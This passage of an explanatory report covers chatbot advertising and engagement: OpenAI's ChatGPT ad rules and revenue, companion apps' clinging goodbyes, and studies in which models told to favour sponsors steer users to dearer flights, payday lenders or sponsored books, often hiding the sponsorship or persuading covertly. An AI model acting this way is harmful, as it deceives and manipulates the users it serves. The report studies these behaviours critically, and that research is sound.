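The study shows what attached users can experience, but not how common those experiences are. The researchers recruited through online communities and contacted some people who had already posted about their relationships. Participants chose which excerpts to share, and some were recalling relationships that had ended. Chen and Hiniker conclude that the companions are designed to keep their users, but they studied the chatbots' replies and the users' experiences, not the companies' decisions.

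### Why flattery and dependence can cost a company money

A company that wants to keep subscribers for years has reason to avoid flattery and clinginess, since flattery can make a chatbot useless for advice and clinginess can frighten people away. The woman whose AI companion threatened suicide said she was now scared to try another AI relationship. De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 adults to imagine receiving one of the goodbye replies. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the companion said it needed them and 74 after it described grabbing their arm.

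But "one more thing" scored 43, no worse than the neutral farewell, and it had kept people in the chat longest. The threat of losing customers should therefore discourage crude manipulation more than subtle kinds. However, participants were only saying what they would do with an imaginary app, and someone attached to a companion might put up with more.

Too much optimisation can also reduce the engagement it is meant to increase. The reward model scored replies from V12, one of Meta's social chat models, above those from the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, an unusually strong result. Yet engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team then aimed for less extreme scores in later versions. Because the tests lasted a week, this safeguard protects users only from changes that drive them away quickly. Flattery that raised use in the first week but destroyed trust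 in the sixth month would pass such a test.

### Telling design from accident

Chai and Meta's social chat team both chose engagement as a goal and said so in their papers. Meta AI's constant goodbyes were a side effect, since nobody would design an assistant to end a conversation when the user says hello. The flattery in OpenAI's model also seems to have been unintended, although the company chose to release the model despite the testers' doubts.

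Companion chatbots that cling to users are harder to classify. De Freitas and colleagues say it is unknown whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' instructions or other effects of training. Features outside the model are better evidence of intent. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her companion sent her phone notifications asking where she was. A language model might produce the jealous wording by itself, but people at the company had to build the notifications and decide how many messages were free.

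How a company responds to a side effect it discovers is also informative. OpenAI withdrew its update within days. If a company learned that its companion app's goodbyes were manipulative and left them in place, it would be making a choice, even if the behaviour began as an accident. Outsiders can rarely check this, because public research on how companies shape a chatbot's personality was still scarce in mid-2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Companies could make checking easier by publishing their reward signals and the weight of each, as Han and colleagues did for hearts.

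## How does advertising change what a chatbot company allows?

Users can weaken a chatbot's limits by giving high ratings to replies that break them. Advertisers can instead refuse to pay for space beside ChatGPT conversations that might embarrass them. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, and has revised its ad rules seven times since it first published them in March.

### How an ad reaches a conversation

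OpenAI shows ads to adults on the Free plan and on Go, a subscription that cost $8 a month in the United States when the company announced the ads. Free users can turn ads off, but OpenAI then allows them fewer messages a day and withholds some tools, such as image generation.

An ad usually appears below ChatGPT's reply, labelled as sponsored. The system that picks the ad runs separately from the one that writes the reply. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to look for matching ads. A language model also uses the chat to suggest ads. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the ad, and advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks but not the conversation.

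If several ads fit, OpenAI holds a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In an invented example, a user asks for a quick dinner recipe. A meal-kit company bids up to $3 a click and a carmaker bids $5, but the system rates their relevance at 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying bid by relevance gives 2.4 for the meal kit and 1.0 for the car, so the meal kit wins. The winner of such an auction usually pays only what it needed to beat the runner-up, here 1.0/0.8, or $1.25. Because bids are weighted by relevance, OpenAI earns most from conversations in which someone is about to buy something, which is rarely the case in a long talk about loneliness.

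### Which conversations carry no ads

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, divides the conversations excluded from advertising into two groups. "Brand-unsafe contexts" are those advertisers would not want to appear beside, including sexual content, graphic violence, weapons, gambling and political campaigning. "Sensitive user contexts" are those in which the user is vulnerable, including unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, a sensitive health condition affecting the user or someone close to them, grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship. OpenAI presents this second group as a protection for users, but it also protects brands, since few companies would want their ad below a message about a dying parent.

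Automated systems do most of the reviewing, with some human oversight. They check what the conversation is about, whether a sensitive subject is central to it, and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. An ad for a grocery service can appear when someone asks which breakfasts are high in protein, but it shouldn't appear when they ask what their mother should eat now that she has kidney disease. OpenAI gives no error rates for these decisions in the policy, so outsiders don't know how often ads appear in sensitive conversations like the second one.

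Under OpenAI's ad policy, some romantic conversations can carry ads and others can't. An adult who asks ChatGPT to play a boyfriend who has missed them all day has not obviously entered an excluded context. If the scene becomes erotic, OpenAI should stop showing ads, and the fictional framing doesn't automatically make the conversation eligible. It should also stop if the user says that they no longer need friends because they have ChatGPT. The ad policy doesn't require the chatbot to refuse in either case.

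### What changed between January and November

OpenAI announced its advertising plans in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) and promised not to place ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It repeated the promise when the ad test began in February. The November text is much longer and, for some topics, narrower.

| Conversation | January and February 2026 | November 2026 |
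|---|---|---|
| Health | No ads | No ads near a sensitive condition of the user, a relative or a close friend |
| Mental health | No ads | No ads near a crisis or a specific person's significant distress |
| Politics | No ads | No ads near advocacy, persuasion, campaigning or contentious social issues |
| Legal and financial advice | Not named, but off limits until April | Ads possible, except near urgent legal jeopardy or serious financial hardship |
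| Sexual content | Not named | No ads |
| Emotional dependence | Not named | No ads |

OpenAI loosened its ad policy most in April, when it ended its blanket ban on ads alongside medical, legal and financial advice. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* reports that a spokesperson gave general questions about exercise or diet as examples of where ads might now appear. By comparing archived copies of the policy, Marketing Brew also found that OpenAI tightened it soon afterwards by adding "personal health conversations" to the sensitive contexts. The company had little need to name these while it kept ads away from all medical advice, so together the two changes replaced a broad exclusion with a narrower one.

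OpenAI's advertising rules on emotional dependence have become clearer and possibly stricter. The January wording didn't mention it, though the list of topics was open-ended. By June the policy excluded "emotionally reliant contexts" and "sensitive user journeys", terms that Jason Snyder, a lawyer at an advertising industry body, thought needed clearer definitions (Snyder, in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*). The November version gives examples instead, such as "exclusive attachment or displacement of human support". OpenAI calls this update a clarification. It may also slightly loosen the rules on health, because a question about one's own mild cold is a personal health conversation but hardly a sensitive condition.

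OpenAI's launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), is out of date on health ads. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* pointed out in August that OpenAI had updated the announcement three times without correcting the old promise. The article also covers a July test by SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking software. SE Ranking sent ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts and got ads on 28.69% of those about healthcare. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules, because the prompts were shopping queries, not accounts of someone's illness.

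### Who may advertise

OpenAI decides separately which businesses can buy ads. It mostly accepts sellers of ordinary consumer goods, travel, local services and digital products. It rejects dating apps, adult companion apps, alcohol, gambling and political campaigns. In the United States, it admits some health and financial advertisers case by case, including hospitals, health insurers, credit card companies and personal lenders. Licensed lawyers have also been able to advertise there since August, though Search Engine Journal reported earlier that month that the policy still excluded them.

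A hospital can buy ads in ChatGPT, but its ad should not appear when a user describes their own cancer. A law firm can advertise, but not to someone who has just been arrested. These advertisers would probably pay the most to appear in the conversations where OpenAI doesn't allow ads.

One of OpenAI's rules for advertisers is openly commercial. Since September, the company has reserved the right to decline ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position. It could use this rule to reject ads for a rival chatbot even if they meet every other standard.

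### Which limits do advertisers want?

Advertisers want proof that their ads stay out of embarrassing conversations. OpenAI is developing pilots with two companies that check ad placements, DoubleVerify and IAS, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI also lets some advertisers list "Negative Phrases" to meet their own placement requirements. *The AI chat ad frontier*, a guest column in AdExchanger, suggested that brands may also want to hold back ads when a model's answer is uncertain, to keep them from appearing beside a false claim.

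OpenAI loses little by following advertisers' wishes on sex and romance. Most household brands don't want to appear beside an erotic story, and dating and companion apps, which have the most obvious interest in romantic chats, can't buy ads. Health is different because there are willing buyers. The agency Havas told Marketing Brew that it had been "pushing" OpenAI to let drug companies advertise. The November list of health categories includes disease awareness campaigns but not prescription drugs.

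The revisions so far match this difference in demand. OpenAI allowed ads in medical, legal and financial conversations, where advertisers wanted to appear, and kept them out of sexual ones. Its own explanation, that the old rule was too blunt, is also reasonable, since an ad for running shoes below a question about exercise does little harm. But if that were the only reason, OpenAI should be equally quick to allow ads in harmless conversations that nobody wants to sponsor, such as a discussion of kissing scenes in Jane Austen adaptations.

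Tools like Negative Phrases may lead to looser general rules. If a cautious bank can keep its own ads away from topics it dislikes, OpenAI has less need to keep every other advertiser's ads away from them.

Brand safety also puts less pressure on ChatGPT's replies than on a companion app's. If ChatGPT writes a love scene, OpenAI can show no ad below it and still sell ads beside other replies, such as recipes. An app devoted to romance produces few replies of that kind.

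### Why frequent use still pays

OpenAI promised in January that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, later said the company wanted to be judged on whether ads help people get things done, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI says we are clearly in the advertising business now*. Its pricing gives these statements some support. Most campaigns now use bidding based on clicks or outcomes, according to *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), so an hour of chat without a click earns almost nothing.

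Someone who uses ChatGPT every day gives OpenAI more chances to show a relevant ad than someone who uses it once a month. This weakens the effect of excluding ads from conversations that involve emotional dependence. Suppose a dependent user sends 100 messages a day, 60 of them in conversations where OpenAI shows no ads. The other 40, about dinner, travel or what to watch, can still carry ads. A casual user who sends ten ordinary messages offers only a quarter as much space. OpenAI can therefore still earn ad income from a dependent user's habit of turning to ChatGPT for everything, even though it earns none from the dependent conversations.

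Each exclusion also reduces the ad space OpenAI can sell, although space doesn't seem to be scarce yet. In SE Ranking's July test, only 26% of the commercial prompts returned an ad, and about one ad in seven matched its prompt no better than it matched a randomly chosen one. If the exclusions covered a tenth of all conversations that could otherwise carry ads, dropping them all would increase the space by about 11% (100/90), whereas showing ads in twice as many eligible conversations would double the number of ads.

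OpenAI seems to be showing more ads in the conversations where it already allows them. The number of ads per user per hour in the United States rose 105% between April and late July, according to Sensor Tower figures in Marketing Brew's *OpenAI lays out ad-credit policies*. This growth didn't require people to chat longer or about more sensitive things. Pressure to loosen the exclusions for sensitive topics should increase once OpenAI has filled most of the ad space in ordinary conversations, or if health conversations turn out to be worth much more than the rest.

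### Revenue and users' trust

OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. In March, about six weeks after launch, ads were bringing in over $100 million annualised, which is recent income scaled up to a full year (Newswav's *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*). The rate reached $1 billion in August and $2 billion before the holiday season. In early December, the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said it stood at $3 billion after Cyber Monday on November 30 (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform, and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

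The latest rate is about 7.5% of OpenAI's total at its third-quarter pace, up from about 2% in August. Holiday shopping inflated it, and it may fall in January.

Even at this pace, ads bring in only about $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, while a subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240. The average includes subscribers, teenagers and people in countries without ads, so OpenAI earns more than that from each person who sees ads. Still, losing one subscriber over an annoying restriction costs OpenAI roughly as much as losing the ad income from a hundred average users. For now, subscribers' wishes should matter more than advertisers' when the two conflict.

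In April, OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI notches $1 billion ad milestone*. The total will be only about $0.9 billion if income rose steadily between the reported rates and stays at an annual rate of $3 billion in December. A shortfall that large gives managers a reason to allow ads in more conversations, though no public evidence shows that it has influenced a particular rule.

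In late March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users seldom dismissed ads. By the end of August, it said that its measures of trust, relevance and experience had "remained strong", a weaker claim because a measure can fall somewhat and still be strong. Neither announcement includes the survey questions, the results or a comparison with people who saw no ads. The low dismissal rate is also ambiguous, since people can ignore an ad without dismissing it. The six weeks before the March report were too short to show whether people would confide less in ChatGPT once they were used to seeing ads there.

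Critics doubted from the start that the limits would last. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) warned in January that "health" was a vague term and that companies tend to abandon voluntary limits under commercial pressure. OpenAI narrowed the health exclusion within three months, although it recorded the change in a public changelog. The article also raised concerns about ads for alcohol and gambling, which OpenAI still rejects.

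### How other companies treat ads

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared the official documentation of major AI products. The table shows the companies' positions as of May 2026, several of which may have changed since.

| Product | Official position on ads, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Labelled ads below replies on the Free and Go plans |
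| AI Overviews (Google) | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the AI summaries in search results |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Ads below replies, chosen using the whole conversation in a session |
| Meta AI | Chats may influence ads on Meta's other services; no disclosed paid placement in the chat |
| Grok (xAI) | No official description of paid ads in the chatbot |
| Perplexity | Users can buy products; advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
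| Claude (Anthropic) | No ads beside chats, no advertiser influence on replies, no unrequested product placements |

Qiu and Mei also found no official description of paid ads in Google's Gemini app, so Google was selling ads around AI answers in its search engine but apparently not in its chatbot.

Meta uses chats to choose ads that appear elsewhere, which avoids much of the brand-safety problem because no brand has to appear beside an awkward conversation. Advertisers then have less reason to demand limits on what the chatbot says, while Meta still benefits when people talk to the chatbot more.

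Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude ad-free removes the pressures that come from advertisers. Anthropic still wants to keep its subscribers and business customers happy, so *Claude is a space to think* overstates the pledge's effect when it says that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer". One reason for the pledge was that a significant share of conversations with Claude involve sensitive or deeply personal topics, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free*. Under rules like OpenAI's, many of those conversations could not carry ads anyway. Anthropic also gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would, because it earns most of its money from businesses. It has used the absence of ads to promote Claude, including in a Super Bowl campaign.

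### Have ads changed what ChatGPT may say?

No public evidence so far shows that advertising has changed what chatbot companies allow. The documented changes concern where ads appear and who can buy them. In December 2025, reports suggested that OpenAI's models could give priority to sponsored content in their replies. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, responded in January that ads would not influence answers (PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*). Experiments in which researchers instruct a model to favour a sponsor show that a company could do this, but they are not evidence that OpenAI does.

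OpenAI shelved its adult mode in March 2026, about six weeks after the first ads appeared. This is the most suggestive coincidence, but none of the reported objections came from advertisers. A company seeking ads from household brands might well hesitate to launch erotica in the same product, but OpenAI could have kept ads out of erotic chats or offered those chats only on ad-free plans. Advertisers may have contributed to investors' worries about OpenAI's reputation, which would make them an indirect cause at most.

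Better evidence would have to compare ChatGPT's behaviour with and without ads. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as how much a commercially motivated intervention changes the probability that a system recommends a product, and the same approach works for restrictions. OpenAI introduced ads country by country, starting with the United States, so a researcher could have sent identical requests from free accounts in countries with and without ads, before and after each launch. Suppose refusals of romantic role-play rose from 10% to 16% where ads arrived and from 10% to 15% where they didn't. Advertising could then explain about one percentage point of the six-point increase.

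This comparison would miss a change that OpenAI made for everyone. If the company trained a single model to be more prudish so that it could sell ads, refusals would rise equally in both groups. Unless the researcher looked for them, the comparison would also miss subtle changes in framing, such as answers that present buying something as the natural solution to a problem without naming a brand. Ads are now available in 89 countries, so fewer places remain for comparison.

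## Will a chatbot favour a sponsor over its user when instructed to?

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Breaking such a promise would be technically easy, because a company can add one sentence to the system prompt telling the model to favour a sponsor. Researchers have tested how models respond to such a sentence, and whether people notice.

### Flights, maths problems and payday loans

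*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in simulated conversations. In the main test, the model was an assistant on a flight-booking website, and a user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model saw two similar flights, one for $500 to $699 and one from a sponsoring airline for $1,200 to $1,500. The system prompt asked the model to prioritise three sponsoring airlines but did not order it to recommend them. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial so a model's preference for a particular airline would not distort the results.

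Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. At the average prices, a user who followed that advice would pay $750 extra. At a 10% commission, one of the rates the researchers later tried, the website would earn $135 on the ticket, less than a fifth of the user's extra cost.

In a second test, the user had already chosen the unsponsored flight and asked to book it. The researchers checked whether the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway, praised it more, or left out its price or the fact that it was sponsored. In a third, the user wanted help with a maths problem and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. In the last, the user needed money, for example to buy insulin for a younger brother, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans. In the maths and loan tests, the researchers used the system prompt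 to instruct the model to promote sponsors only when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit.

| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Brought up the sponsored flight unasked | Left out the sponsorship when it did | Promoted a study service | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% | 47% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% | 0% | 71% |
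| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% | 31–39% | Over 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 28–90% | 95–100% | 25% | 0–1% |

Most of the ranges cover different kinds of users and reasoning settings. The wide range for Claude and the one for Gemini's study services also reflect conflicting figures in the paper.

A model that did well on one test could do badly on another. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the more expensive flight least often of the four models and almost never suggested a payday lender, but it hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned the sponsored flight. GPT-5.1 never advertised a study service to someone with a maths problem, but it usually suggested a payday lender to someone in financial trouble. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights. Models that misled users did so by leaving out information or praising one option more. For example, Grok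 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably in about 95% of the replies that mentioned it.

The flight results are weaker evidence of a fault than the payday loan results. A booking assistant that favours partner airlines is doing what the website asked, as a shop assistant might, and developers need models that follow instructions. In the payday loan test, the instruction left the decision to the model, and nine of the ten models tested still suggested the lenders most of the time. Claude's refusals show that a model can follow this kind of instruction without promoting a harmful product.

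### Who gets the worse advice?

Wu and colleagues also told the models about each user's life, with some users described as neurosurgeons or senior lawyers and others as fast food or warehouse workers. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of the well-off users and 49% of the poorer ones. When models reasoned before answering, the rate rose by about 17 points for well-off users. It fell by 9 points for poorer users, but that change was within the margin of error.

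To find out what drove these choices, the researchers stated the user's wealth and the website's commission, and fitted this equation to each model's answers:

P(sponsored) = σ(*α* + *β*(*c* − *s*)/*w* + *γrs*)

Here *c* is the price of the cheaper flight, *s* the price of the sponsored flight, *w* the user's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A large *β* means the model responds to how much the more expensive flight would hurt the user, and a large *γ* means it responds to how much the company would earn. An extra $750 is 75% of the wealth of someone with $1,000, but under 0.4% of the wealth of someone with $200,000.

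Most models changed their recommendations according to the user's wealth, but the commission had a smaller and less consistent effect. This suggests that they followed the sponsorship instruction largely regardless of how profitable it was, and departed from it mainly when the user couldn't afford the ticket. Even when the user had only enough money for the cheaper flight, models recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time on average.

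### Did the results hold up?

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open models, which anyone can download, and on two of the original 23, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%. All ten open models favoured the sponsor more often when the user was well off. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations from 10–15% to about 90%, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% made almost no difference.

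The payday-loan result was more extreme than in the original. The open models promoted the lenders in 96% of replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. However, the grading software counted any mention of a payday loan as a promotion, including a warning against one. The researchers checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%, but a sample that small can't rule out an overcount of nearly 10%.

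The two studies agree less well on individual models. GPT-3.5 Turbo brought up the sponsored flight unasked in 11% of trials, compared with 73% to 86% in the original study. GPT-4o recommended it 45% of the time, below the 71% that Maier and colleagues inferred from the original study. They suspect that OpenAI changed the model between the two studies.

The replication's closest match to the original, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, seems to come from comparing values in different units. Maier and colleagues compare their *α* of 0.81 with the original 0.86, but theirs is in log-odds, equivalent to a probability of about 69%. The original figure appears to be a probability already, because the same table lists 0 for Claude Opus 4.5, which never chose the sponsored flight in that test, and a log-odds of 0 would mean 50%. If so, the gap is about 17 percentage points.

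The results also depended heavily on how replies were graded. Both teams used a language model to classify many of the replies. On the same 1,000 replies, Maier and colleagues got a sponsored rate of 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which model graded them. An early version of their code gave 4.7% because the grading model ran out of room to answer. The finding that many models comply with a mild request to favour a sponsor is therefore much more reliable than any single percentage.

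### A short request from the user

Maier and colleagues then tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a sentence to their message.

| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
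| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The study's title attributes the result to the table, but the request for a table also told the model to pick the cheapest flight. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked nearly as well on the open models. The experiment therefore shows that users who know what they want and say so usually get it. Knowing what to ask for is easy with two similar flights but harder when choosing a therapist or laptop, where users want advice because they don't know what to look for.

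A request like this can also fail if the company controls what the model sees. In these tests the model could see both flights, but a website could leave out the cheaper one. Someone who needs money for insulin today is also unlikely to ask for a neutral comparison of lenders.

Companies can also add instructions that protect users, but a vague one may do little. GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26% when the system prompt told it to act only in the customer's interest. The user's request for a table reduced them to zero. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more with the same instruction than without it, often over 90% of the time. A company that wants to protect its users would do better to write a specific rule and test it.

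### How far can a chatbot move people's choices?

The flight tests had no human users, so they can't show whether anyone would take the advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) tested this in two preregistered experiments, recording their predictions before collecting the data. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and the readers expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

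One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot that showed its recommendations in a row people could swipe through. For one of these four, the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For the other three, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of those three groups also saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and for another, the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

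| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The bookshop chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers found no significant differences between them. Claude therefore didn't show the relative restraint it had shown in the flight test. This could be because the bookshop's instruction to persuade was much more direct, and because a sponsored book wasn't deliberately more expensive than the others, so the model had less reason to protect the user.

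### Why persuasion worked better than placement

People in the second group could see all the recommended books and read a neutral description of each, so the order gave them little reason to prefer the first. The difference between chat placement and search placement was small enough to be due to chance. Placement may still be worth paying for, since an increase from 20% to 26.8% would mean a third more sales. It may also matter more when software chooses, since *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that AI shopping agents had strong position biases.

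Persuasion changed how the chatbot described the books. In the group with open persuasion, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, almost always praised the sponsored book with superlatives, and tied it to what the reader had said about themselves. It described the other books flatly or with caveats. The chatbot rarely made false claims.

Criticising the alternatives seems to have mattered more than praising the sponsor. Caveats about other books were the strongest predictor of a sponsored choice, followed by flat descriptions of them. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics and may have used more of them on readers who were easy to persuade. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its aim, it described the other books more fully and personalised less. Concealed persuasion kept about 40% of open persuasion's gain over placement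 alone and roughly halved the detection score, so a company that feared exposure might accept the smaller gain.

### Did people notice, and did they mind?

After choosing a book, participants said whether the system had seemed biased, and those who said yes named the books they thought it had favoured. The detection score is the share of named books that were sponsored, or zero for people who noticed no bias. With open persuasion, only 22.3% of participants noticed bias, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives an average detection score of 17.9%.

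The score probably understates how many people saw the labels. Someone who reads "Sponsored" beside a book may regard it as normal advertising and report no bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the label but did not apply it to the chatbot's arguments.

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true effect could range from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. More than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book despite the warning and labels, but this doesn't show that labels are useless. The labelled and unlabelled groups also took part in separate experiments a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

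To measure how much people valued their choice, the researchers offered them $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion produced genuine conviction, but most people took the dollar even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so few participants can have cared much about their choice. The chatbot's recommendations also came only from a search for what the reader had asked for, so a steered reader may have ended up with a book that suited them about as well. The experiment shows how far a chatbot can move a choice, but provides little evidence of how much this harms the user.

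The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points with chat placement, but hardly changed with search. If 35% had kept their book at first, a fall of 5 points would mean about one in seven of them changed their minds. A company could therefore lose some sales and trust by steering its users, but this discourages it only if people find out.

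### What labels do elsewhere

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) studied ads embedded in a chatbot's replies. According to *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), participants often failed to recognise the ads even when the reply carried a disclosure. Labels seem to affect AI agents more. In other experiments that *Ads for Agents* summarises, agents were less likely to pick an item marked "Sponsored", though this effect weakened when the system prompt said that the agent worked for a booking platform.

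A label can also change where people prefer to see an ad. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,576 human judgments on versions of the same answer with the same ad in four positions. Labelling the ad shifted people's preference towards the end of the answer. A labelling rule might therefore encourage companies to move ads out of the middle of a reply, even if the label doesn't make people much more sceptical. Advertisers would oppose this, because people tended to dislike the positions where ads were easiest to notice.

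### Rules that separate ads from answers

A company can separate ads from answers by putting ads in a marked space outside the reply, or by keeping commercial goals out of the system that writes the reply. The book experiments suggest that the second matters more. A company could put every ad in a labelled box and still instruct its model to add caveats about the sponsor's rivals, and users would see nothing unusual in the answer.

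This is an inference, because no group in the experiments saw ads placed outside the reply, as ChatGPT's are. The placement group saw unlabelled sponsored books among the recommendations.

Salvi and colleagues recommend keeping product recommendations separate from commercial goals, having independent auditors inspect system prompts and model behaviour, and possibly restricting some persuasive techniques. Auditors would need to read what the chatbot writes about unsponsored products, because looking only for excessive praise would miss much of the steering. Qiu and Mei distinguish influence through product mentions from influence through framing, steering people towards an action, and shaping their preferences over time. Companies and researchers have concentrated on product mentions, which are the easiest to detect.

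### Is any company doing this?

The experiments can't show whether any named company's product favours sponsors in this way, because the researchers wrote the instructions, chose the sponsors and built the test settings themselves. The models date from early 2026 or before, and later ones may behave differently.

The available evidence on real products is more reassuring about ChatGPT than about the tools chatbots use. Pouryousef and colleagues knew of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot, which found that ChatGPT placed ads below its replies, separate from the text. Their own November 2026 study examined outside services that chatbots and agents use for tasks such as product search. Only 579 of the 101,363 services they could open showed evidence of advertising. But only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they examined carried an explicit sponsored label, and many were ordinary-looking links that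 earned the service a commission.

A chatbot could therefore pass on paid recommendations even if its company had sold no ads and given no instructions. The company could require outside services to label paid results, then show those labels to users directly. Otherwise the user depends on the model to repeat the label, and Pouryousef and colleagues didn't measure how often models do.

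## How far do laws, lawsuits and business partners hold the limits in place?

A company may lose nothing by steering users towards a sponsor if they never notice, and a companion app can profit from dependence as long as people keep paying. Governments, courts and business partners can make loose limits expensive even when users are happy with them. China has gone furthest in regulating companion chatbots. Its rule on emotional dependence took effect on July 15, 2026, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all withdrew companion features on that date or shortly before.

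### What China's rule bans

The rule bans virtual partners and virtual relatives only for minors, as Sixth Tone correctly reported in the headline *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). An adult in China may still have an AI boyfriend, although the rule forbids pornographic content for everyone. Some headlines made the rule sound like the end of AI romance. In *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote that the rule had forced the three companies to pull their companion apps.

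A law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows that the rule covers services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. It exempts customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve such interaction. For users of any age, a company may not:

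- pander to users excessively, inducing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships;
- manipulate users psychologically into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests;
- make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence;
- obstruct users who ask to leave, for example by continuing the conversation.

Lawyers disagree about how to read the first of these bans. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) joins pandering, dependence and damaged relationships with "and", which suggests that a company breaks the rule only if all three occur. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives, which makes the ban much wider. Under the narrow reading, regulators could still use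 the ban on making dependence a goal, but would need evidence of the company's intent.

The ban on obstructing an exit is more concrete. It would probably cover the "one more thing" replies that kept people chatting in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, at least if the user had clearly asked to stop.

Companies must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and show a prominent warning to anyone who seems to be growing dependent. They need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from the chats. They must file a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Just Security points out that this assessment covers how long people use the service but has no category for emotional dependence, even though addressing that risk sets the rule apart from American law.

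### Why three companies withdrew their companions

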